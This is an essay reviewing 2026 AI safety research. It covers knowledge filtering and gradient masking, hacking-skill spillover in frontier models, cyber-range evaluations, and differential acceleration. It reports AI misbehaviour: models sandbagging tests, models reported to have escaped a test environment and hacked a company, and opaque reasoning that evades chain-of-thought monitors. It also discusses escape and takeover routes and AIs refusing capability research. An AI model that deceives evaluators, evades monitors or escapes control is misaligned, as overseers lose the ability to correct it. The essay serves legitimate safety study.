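O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons. Its questions are a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that presents each option separately and checks which one the model rates most probable. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce overall performance on 53 academic subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading.

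Ignorance is only useful as a safeguard if it survives fine-tuning, the further training that anyone with a model's weights can do on texts of their choice. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models still resisted fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. Circuit breaking, one of the rival safeguards, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles that contained no biology, even though they weren't trying to break it. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

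Ten thousand steps isn't much for a serious attacker, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be much harder to collect. Getting this data is a real obstacle for a lone attacker, but less of one for a government.

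The bigger weakness is that a model can use facts it never learned if someone supplies them. On 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking lowered their performance, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the AI's help. This is somewhat reassuring about misuse but less so about an AI acting alone, because an AI with web access can look up a fact whenever it notices that it needs one. Filtering therefore removes an ability only for as long as the fact is hard to find. A company could use this weakness by giving trusted researchers a version connected to a restricted library and everyone else a version without it.

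The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had another AI rewrite the biology documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the altered documents into the later part of training. This helped very little, and fine-tuning on the altered documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

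### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering depends on knowing which texts to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, are mainly concerned that labels are unreliable. They report that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Loosening the filter lets dangerous texts through, while tightening it removes ordinary science.

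Their alternative, selective gradient masking, trains the model on all the text but confines the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the network. Normally every text adjusts every parameter a little, but here a text's label determines which parameters it adjusts. After training, the developer sets the parameters in that small part to zero.

| Training text | Adjusts the removable part | Adjusts the rest |
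|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | yes | no |
| Labelled as something else | no | yes |
| Unlabelled | yes | yes |

While the model trains on text labelled as something else, the removable part is also switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.

The third row explains how the method copes with missing labels. Once the removable part contains some knowledge of the subject, it does most of the work on further texts about that subject, and so it receives most of the adjustments from them, even if nobody labelled them. In one test, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore

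965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, all the unlabelled text would have gone into the model, a leakage of 100%. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, the method would work better on large models, but frontier models are thousands of times larger than the ones tested.

In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology articles as well as a model that had never had biology removed. The methods they compared included RMU, a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge a model has already learned.

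| How the biology was removed | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The first row probably means that RMU mostly hid the model's knowledge of biology rather than removing it, since the model relearned it much faster than it would have learned it afresh. Gradient masking worked as well as the strictest filter and preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. But it slowed training on general knowledge by 5% to 6%, and its resistance to relearning may have come partly from the model being slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models that were equally undertrained, the later stages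 of its relearning were similar to those of the model trained without biology articles.

The experiment also measured only how well the model predicts encyclopedia articles. Models this small are too weak for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so the result shows that the method can remove knowledge of a subject, but not that doing so would make a model less dangerous.

One training run can produce two versions of a model, one with certain knowledge and one without it. The two would differ in that one ability and be nearly equal in the others. A company could use the full version for defensive research under close supervision and release the version without the knowledge.

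This is much harder for a model that has already finished its main training. Mixture-of-experts models contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) describes moving hazardous biology knowledge into extra experts and then cutting those out. With gradient masking alone, the rest of the model still scored 68.4% on the WMDP biology test. Masking keeps new knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't remove the knowledge already in them.

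The full method also makes the old experts forget and directs hazardous topics to the new ones. Leaving out the forgetting gave a score of 65.9%, and leaving out the redirection gave 70.2%, so both are necessary. Even with both, removing the new experts left 30 to 37 points of biology knowledge, which a final cleanup had to remove. Because that cleanup, like RMU, happens after the main training, its durability matters at least as much as the score it produces.

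### Why hacking is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked for biology because scientific facts are precise and a model learns each one from a small share of its training documents. Nobody can work out from general principles, for example, which mutations researchers found in a particular flu virus. Filtering has worked less well on toxic language. Models that had never read toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than models that had, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. Behaving badly also requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost anywhere.

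Hacking is different from both, because finding security flaws takes many of the same skills as writing and debugging code. A filter can remove hacking tutorials and lists of known attacks, but an AI that understands programs well can rediscover many of those attacks. Removing the skill completely would probably also remove much of the AI's ability to program, and therefore most of its usefulness for experimental alignment research.

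Anthropic's 2026 models provide some evidence, though not from controlled experiments. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April, shortly after revealing that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws. According to ITPro, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Opus 4.7. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, while its general abilities had improved. This is consistent with a successful reduction, but without a model trained the same way minus those efforts, we can't tell how much they achieved or whether hacking ability would have stayed level anyway.

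Claude Opus 5, released in July, is a more informative case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic had said much the same about Sonnet 5, whose hacking skills were modest, but those of Opus 5 were strong. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at hacking at the time. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw to take control of a program.

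| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

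Complete exploits of Chrome's engine rose from 2 to 99 in one model generation. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, nearly all of this increase was spillover, meaning a change in one ability caused by training aimed at others. Not training a dangerous skill therefore doesn't keep it low when it depends on general coding ability.

The spillover was uneven, however. Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into exploits. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic described this gap as deliberate, saying it had avoided training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. Anthropic judged the two models about equal at AI research and development. On one hard test of speeding up language-model training, Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold speed-up and Mythos 5 an 8-fold one. So the two models had similar research skills, but Opus 5 was clearly less dangerous, at least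 in developing exploits. This is some of the best evidence that danger doesn't always rise in step with research skill across frontier systems.

The gap was also short-lived. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all of the reported cyber tests. But later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test it included. Opus 5.5's research skills were at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1, so it no longer had the combination that made Opus 5 interesting. Further spillover or different training could explain the change. Either way, a developer could have relied on weak exploit-writing for about two months.

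Anthropic now also separates versions of a model by who can use them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. This approach leaves the model's abilities unchanged but makes the dangerous ones harder to reach. It can work well against misuse by outsiders, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards. It also does little to address a model that tries to cause harm from inside the company, where trusted staff use it with fewer restrictions.

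### Raising conceptual ability

Developers can also widen the region where AI is useful but still manageable by strengthening the abilities that alignment research needs. Conceptual research is the obvious target because RLVR improves it least. In 2026, AI safety researchers debated this approach, called differential acceleration, which means speeding up some abilities more than others.

How much spillover is acceptable depends on where the system starts. Suppose a model's only obstacle to being useful is its conceptual skill, p, which must reach 6, and that it becomes too dangerous when its strategic reasoning, s, reaches 7. If every point gained in p also adds k points to s, training brings the model into the band only if

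k < (7 − s) / (6 − p)

If a model starts at p = 3 and s = 4, spillover must stay below 1. If s starts at 5.5, the limit falls to 0.5. A developer who waits until the model is close to the danger edge therefore needs a much more precise way of raising its conceptual skill.

Supporters of differential acceleration argue that, to take over safety research, AI systems need to be trustworthy, good at running experiments, and good at messy questions that no experiment settles. The systems will probably become good at experiments whatever safety researchers do, because companies want that too. A handoff is also safer if the AI is less capable overall. Supporters therefore want to improve AI's philosophical and conceptual reasoning early, so that developers can hand off the research without waiting for much stronger systems that would acquire these skills anyway.

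The main objection is that the same weaknesses hold back alignment research and AI development. Current models reason poorly about messy questions, judge evidence badly, and become unreliable when nothing checks their answers. Fixing any of these would help an AI choose alignment experiments, but also help it choose between ideas for a new model architecture. Critics add that faster AI development would leave less time for everything else, including efforts to slow AI down.

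Anthropic's experience with Opus 5 gives this objection some support. Anthropic reports that the model speeds up the company's work mainly in engineering, and much less in research judgement. Judgement therefore seems to be scarce in AI development as well as in alignment. METR (2026) used five tasks to assess how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI development, including a constrained version of an AI research contest and a set of conceptual arguments. This choice suggests that METR considers conceptual skill relevant to AI development, but it doesn't show that training on arguments would improve a model's engineering.

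Critics also worry that a technique developed to improve one ability could be used to improve others, even if the ability itself doesn't transfer. Asking a model to think step by step looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped lead to reasoning models. A company that saw a method work for philosophy could soon apply it to chip design.

Supporters reply that step-by-step reasoning was an exception. AI developers often tell them that training on one kind of task doesn't generalize far, and that philosophy is too far from what customers want to justify training on it. Supporters also point out that improving AI's philosophical ability doesn't require a new technique. Someone could record philosophers' discussions as training data, write test questions, or do the tedious work of making an existing grader reliable on philosophical essays. And a method that relies on imperfect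 graders is of little use in mathematics or engineering, where companies can already use exact checks.

#### The rare-language analogy

Another objection is that the supporters' claims conflict. Supporters tend to believe that conceptual reasoning is neglected and fairly easy to improve, but also that outsiders can't do much to accelerate AI in general, because companies spend billions on it and have already taken the easy gains. If conceptual reasoning and general AI ability overlap, critics argue, the easy gains in one should also be gains in the other.

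Supporters answer with an analogy to Ainu, a language from northern Japan with very few speakers left. One of those speakers could make AI models much better at Ainu by supplying texts and corrections, and the models would then also be better at debating ethics in Ainu. Debating ethics in Ainu has a lot in common with debating it in English, but nobody would expect the English debates to improve, because the models already had the skills that both kinds of debate share and the speaker added only the missing knowledge of Ainu.

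This shows that the claims are consistent, but not that philosophy is like Ainu. A model that is weak in a rare language mostly lacks vocabulary and grammar, which it would use for nothing else. The analogy is good if models are bad at philosophy because they haven't practised applying skills they already have. But if they are bad at it because they can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, they lack a general skill, and improving it would help with almost everything. Biology and hacking differ in much the same way.

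There is a little evidence for the first reading. A supporter who had worked on a dataset of decision-theory questions recalled seeing two older Claude models, Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, justify a choice by claiming that 0 is greater than 1. The supporter didn't remember such lapses in other subjects. Those models could certainly compare 0 and 1, so a few examples might have been enough to make them do so in decision theory too, with no benefit to AI development. But this is one person's recollection of models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may have fewer gaps that are this easy to fill.

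Engineering and most AI research eventually come down to predictions that turn out true or false, but some philosophical questions may not, such as what people ought to value or what an AI's goals should be. Training on these questions could improve a skill that has little use in building better models. The critics agree that narrow philosophical ability is probably useful for alignment and less useful for AI development, but they doubt that anyone can raise it without also raising messy reasoning in general.

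The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the supporters accept that new general-purpose techniques would spread. A dataset on decision theory probably has little spillover, while a reliable way to reward good judgement where no answer key exists would have a lot. But alignment research may need such a reward method more than it needs the dataset. For example, deciding whether an experiment on today's model is informative about a stronger one takes the kind of judgement that is useful in every research field.

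Neither side cited an experiment that tests the claim directly. Such an experiment would need at least three copies of one model:

1. Train the first copy on conceptual arguments that experts have rated.
2. Give the second copy the same amount of training on something unrelated, to account for general improvements such as clearer answers.
3. Leave the third copy unchanged.
4. Test all three on new arguments and on AI research tasks.

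If the supporters are right, the first copy should do much better than the second on arguments and about the same on AI research. METR's evaluation already includes both kinds of task. The comparison would probably be more informative if run on several model families, because in the RLVR experiments the same mathematics training made one model better at planning and another worse.

Even a clean result might miss the most worrying kind of spillover. Some supporters think an effect on AI development matters less than an effect on abilities that companies aren't trying to train. When many well-funded teams already work on an ability, a safety researcher adds little to it. But training an AI to criticize safety arguments could make it much better at finding flaws in the systems that monitor AI, and nobody else may be working on that ability. Although the skill is valuable in a trusted colleague,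 an AI that wants to escape could use it to get past those systems.

The critics' other main argument is that trust will limit a handoff more than ability does. Models can be dishonest or flatter their users, and a very good philosopher with those habits would be a poor choice to run safety research. Supporters reply that today's models are trustworthy enough for better skills to help, and that Opus 5.5 is already far more useful for experimental alignment work than Opus 4.1 was. Both sides can be right, because conceptual skill makes a model more useful while people check its work, even if nobody fully trusts it. After a handoff, people no longer check the work, so the model needs to be trustworthy as well as skilled.

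### Wei Dai's proposal to teach strategy

In February 2026 the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed raising strategic competence, which most of the arguments for jaggedness would keep low. Dai argues that an AI with good strategic judgement might recognize that it is not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to build a more powerful successor safely. It could then explain this to people and help them arrange a pause. The plan would delay the dangerous step, so it would not require people to solve alignment for superhuman AI first.

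Dai previously favoured improving AI's philosophical competence, so that aligned systems could guide the rest of the transition, but came to think this might be too hard. High-level strategy has some of the same problems, because feedback is rare and training relies on human judgement. But people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and an AI can work up to it from simpler planning tasks that are easier to train on.

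Other researchers had suggested that AI systems should refuse to do research that makes AI more capable. Dai's version relies on persuasion and cooperation instead. A developer could keep training a model until it stopped refusing. Good advice that reached many governments and companies might be harder to suppress, although a developer could also train a model to play down the risks, as one commenter worried.

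Dai states that the proposal works only if the AI is already aligned. If it isn't, being better at strategy helps it take over. A partly misaligned AI might also work out how to make a successor loyal to itself, in which case it would have no reason to recommend a pause.

If most routes to a catastrophe require strategic reasoning, teaching an AI strategy can make it capable enough to cause one, even if it is perfectly aligned. That would move it out of the band where AI is useful but still manageable and into Carlsmith's "spicy zone". An AI's weakness at strategy is a safeguard even when we can't trust the AI. The plan gives up that safeguard for strategic help that is worth having only if we can trust the AI providing it.

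It is also uncertain whether strategic ability is what's missing. Many people already argue that building superhuman AI soon is a bad idea, and they haven't managed to coordinate a pause. An AI that agreed would add another voice, perhaps a more influential one. Recognizing the danger may not take much strategic ability. An AI with decent general reasoning could notice that experts disagree sharply about whether alignment is on track, and conclude that caution is sensible.

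Critics of differential acceleration also object that if AI becomes good at political argument, AI companies may gain more from it than people who want a pause, because the companies will have the strongest models and the most computing power. One answer is to train AI to judge whether a pause is a good idea rather than to campaign for one. Better judgement would favour whichever side is right, rather than whichever side can run the most copies of the AI.

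That version of the proposal also requires less dangerous skills. Judging a policy requires understanding how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond to it, while taking over requires carrying out a plan against people who are trying to stop it and keeping the plan secret for long enough. A model could in principle be much better at judging policies than at taking over, though the similar gap in Opus 5, between finding flaws and exploiting them, didn't last.

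## Capability tests: which abilities make AI dangerous

Opus 5's weakness at writing exploits protected only against attacks that need exploits. To find where AI becomes dangerous, evaluators have to work out which abilities each route to a catastrophe requires, then test for them. The main candidates are hacking, long autonomous work, strategic reasoning, an AI's awareness of its own situation, and reasoning that leaves no readable trace.

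*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill dangerous if it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An AI can therefore score well on a test without posing much danger. The danger also depends on the attacker. Attackers differ in the money, expertise and materials they already have, so the same AI can greatly improve one attacker's chances and barely change another's.

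In biology, for example, the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts with PhDs on open-ended questions, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Non-experts who used a frontier model also had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a difficult virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean 54% of the AI group.) But CSIS cites a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work themselves, and mid-2025 models made no significant difference to how many completed a multistage task. A trial of that size could miss a moderate effect, but the result suggests that a lack of written instructions wasn't the main obstacle.

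An AI can attack computers without a laboratory or materials, so hacking tests are better evidence of real danger than tests of abilities that require them. Because an AI needs only one way to cause harm, hacking could bring it to the point of being dangerous before any other ability does.

### Breaking into a protected network

The AI Security Institute tests hacking at two scales. Each of its 95 narrow tasks tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Its cyber ranges are whole simulated networks, where an AI must plan an attack, link many steps and recover when something fails.

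One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026). Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to gentic.news. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version did better a month later. By December, OpenAI's models were completing a much harder range every time.

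| Result reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

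After the April result, the institute still could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The Zero Energy range helps answer that question. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the institute consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in building it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

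Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in at a median cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, failed every time, though more time or different prompts might have helped.

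Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% (at 95% confidence), which is still very high. At the median price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The conditions were easier than a real attack in several ways:

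- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold.
- Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching or responding.

The test was also harder because the models had no internet access and the network was smaller than most companies', which left fewer ways in. The institute calls the results a floor on what the models can do. In the next version, it plans to separately test starting outside the network and starting inside it.

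The missing security team seems to me the biggest gap, because the models have improved least at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate groups of cyber tasks. The average score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, and the score for simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%, but the score for evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. If 52% were the chance of staying hidden at each of five stages, an attacker would get through all five undetected only 4% of the time.

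Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result. "Hardened" may mean different things in the two cases, and the accidental foothold may have helped the models in Zero Energy. Irregular still concluded that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit serious flaws consistently enough to threaten real systems.

OpenAI gives a model its top cyber risk rating, "Critical", if the model can write working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and the institute thinks the Zero Energy results support that rating.

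A Critical rating describes what a model can do without safeguards, while the danger edge depends on the safeguards in place, so a model can be rated Critical without being past the edge. OpenAI released the model with tighter cyber restrictions and vets people who want broader access. Breaking into one company is also far from a catastrophe, which would probably require getting into many critical systems and doing lasting damage before defenders could respond.

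The lack of a disaster so far is little evidence about what would happen if someone stole the weights of a stronger model. Epoch AI describes an argument that some people find reassuring, which is that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview in many hacking tests, but no disaster followed its release. That is some evidence, but only about one model behind its developer's safeguards over a few months.

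### Did the hacking skill come from coding?

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and it gives a similar account of the earlier Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), Anthropic didn't train that model on security tasks, and the model's hacking skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, attributed the skill to the model's autonomy and sophisticated reasoning.

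Hacking and debugging overlap enough to make this plausible, but general improvement doesn't obviously explain why the jump was so sudden. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Mythos Preview on two new benchmarks that separate finding a flaw from using it. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known, already repaired flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A program checks how far the model gets, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview achieved full control on 21 of the 41, while no other model did so in the same set-up.

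The other benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 flaws in widely used software and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. (Some security features were off, which made the task easier for both.)

A tenfold increase like this can come from much smaller improvements in individual skills, because reliability compounds over the steps of a long task. If an exploit takes eight steps, raising the success rate of each step from 70% to 90% increases the chance of completing it from 6% to 43%. Modest gains in the reliability of general coding could therefore turn a harmless model into a good attacker within one generation.

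OpenAI's progress fits the explanation that cyber skill is a side effect of better coding and autonomy. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the institute's expert-level cyber tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%. Two companies reaching nearly the same level within weeks suggests a common cause, and both had been improving coding and autonomy. This isn't proof, because both could also have trained on security tasks or on data full of security discussions. Only a controlled experiment could show how much of the cyber skill was a side effect.

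By September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The model also led in software engineering and science. This is the clearest case of useful and dangerous abilities rising together, and the 2026 models give little reason to expect an AI that programs brilliantly but can't hack.

The evasion scores are a partial exception, since they stayed flat while scores for the coding-related dangerous skills rose. Two models from one company are a small sample, and a change in the tests or in training could produce the same pattern. Still, the pattern fits the idea that abilities grow fastest where answers can be checked, because a model learning to stay hidden needs a realistic defender to practise against.

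### Long autonomous work

Most routes to a catastrophe take many steps, and an AI that goes wrong after an hour needs a person to correct it. In AI Security Institute tests, models in late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of cyber tasks that models could do was doubling about every eight months, and by May 2026 the institute was reporting that it doubled every few months.

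The institute also runs simplified tests of self-replication, an AI's ability to copy itself onto other computers. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests leave out the owners of the other computers, who would notice the charges. The institute had seen no evidence of models attempting self-replication spontaneously.

Software around a model, called a scaffold, can make up for some of the model's weakness at long tasks by splitting a job into parts, keeping notes and running tools. In late 2024, good scaffolds raised the best success rate on one coding benchmark by almost 40%. A test of the model alone can therefore underestimate how long it can work.

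Developers are also less likely to hold back autonomy than any other ability, because an AI that can run alignment experiments overnight is far more useful than one that needs instructions every half hour. They can more easily restrict what the AI can access while it works, which raises the capability level at which it becomes dangerous without making it much less useful.

### Is strategic reasoning still weak?

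Many arguments that jaggedness makes AI safer depend on AI being poor at strategy, and in 2025 there was good evidence that it was. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model made more money on average than a human player. But every model had runs that broke down, often after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. These failures didn't coincide with the model running out of room for its notes, so a bigger memory might not have fixed them.

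Those models are now almost two years old. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, which it couldn't have done if it still couldn't recover from small mistakes. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. It used fewer actions than the benchmark's human baseline on 96% of the levels. Both results show planning, exploration and recovery from errors, but neither involves an opponent who changes tactics.

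Forecasting has improved just as quickly. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). Separately, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

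Forecasting is part of strategy, since a planner needs to know what will probably happen next. These results are therefore evidence against the idea that AI has poor judgement about the world. But a strategist also has to think of possible plans and predict how people would react to each, while a forecaster only has to predict events that would happen anyway. The people in a forecasting question also don't try to make the forecast wrong, as a strategist's opponents might. And a forecaster can be badly wrong on one question in twenty and still win a tournament, while one such mistake could expose a secret takeover attempt.

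Negotiation games come closer to testing dangerous abilities, because the other players have their own aims and can lie. In 2022 a team at Meta reported that its system Cicero had ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and betray them. Cicero combined a small language model with a separate planning program, so a system doesn't need a strategic language model to play a strategic game well. But the planner could practise against itself because Diplomacy has fixed rules and a short list of legal moves, and no such list exists for gaining power in the real world.

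The best AI systems plan well when no opponent is working against them, and they judge world events about as well as professionals, so it is no longer safe to assume that AI is weak at strategy in general. There is much less evidence about how they perform in long contests against capable people who suspect a trick. Testing them on a cyber range against a skilled security team would be a fairly cheap way to gather some of that evidence, and it would also test evasion.

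### Awareness of its own situation

An AI that planned to act against its developers would need to know that it is an AI, who is watching it, and whether it is in a test or in real use. A human criminal who misuses an AI already knows the equivalent facts about their own situation, so an AI's ability to work out such facts matters mostly for loss of control.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given a random pair with one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have given the test the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better, since language models are good at recognizing the style of a text.

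A model that can recognize a test could also deliberately do badly on the other tests, making it look safer than it is. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models can sometimes do this when told to, but it had no evidence of them doing it unprompted. Although a high score still proves that a model has an ability, a low score is convincing only if there is good evidence that the model was trying.

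To exploit its situation, a model needs other abilities besides knowing what that situation is. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview assesses "secret keeping" and "careful and decisive action" as separate abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026).

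### Reasoning that leaves no trace

Today's leading models write out a chain of thought before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI, for example, monitors the complete records of its models' work, including their chains of thought. This monitoring protects people only if the model has to write its plans down.

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, and this calculation consists of millions of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably. If a plan takes more calculation than the model can do for one word, the model has to work out part of it in the written text, where a monitor can see it. A model that can work out more per word needs to write down less of its reasoning, so a monitor sees less of it.

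Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, measured this in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). Models had to answer math problems immediately, without writing out any steps. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take a typical contest participant about 3.5 minutes, and the length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling every nine months. The exact figure is uncertain because Opus 4.5 estimated the human times. In a related experiment, Greenblatt found that recent models, unlike earlier ones, did better if the prompt repeated the problem or included filler text, even though they still wrote no reasoning.

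If the trend has continued, the figure for late 2026 would be about nine minutes of contest mathematics. That is well short of planning a takeover, and the same models can work for many hours when they write things down. For now, this is a large gap between a useful ability and a dangerous one, but a change in design could close it quickly. Some researchers have proposed models that pass their internal numbers, instead of words, from one step to the next, which is known as "neuralese".

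### Greenblatt's account of why risk grows

In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt gives three separate reasons why more capable AI is riskier. Reasoning that the AI doesn't write down is central to the explanation.

1. A more capable AI is more likely to be badly misaligned without anyone noticing. Stronger opaque reasoning makes it easier to deceive developers strategically. Future training, especially on very long tasks, may also make misalignment more likely.
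2. People will use a more capable AI more widely, check its work less, and trust it with more important systems, because doing so is productive.
3. A more capable AI is more likely to succeed if it does try to cause harm. It could quietly sabotage security or safety research while doing its normal job, or escape its developers' control. After an escape, it would still have to outcompete humanity, which Greenblatt considers difficult even if the company was completely reckless.

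One can treat these as factors in a product:

risk ≈ P(misaligned and undetected) × P(has an opportunity) × P(succeeds)

with each probability conditional on the ones before it. If capability growth doubled all three, the risk would rise eightfold. This is a simplification, but it shows why Greenblatt expects risk to rise fast around the point where AI can replace much of human mental work.

Greenblatt also gives rough numbers for a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. Each number expresses the total risk as a chance of AI takeover that would be about equally bad.

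| What the AI can do | Risk equivalent to a takeover chance of |
|---|---|
| Make AI research and development 3 times as fast | 0.25% |
| Make it 10 times as fast | 5% |
| Automate it completely | 25% |

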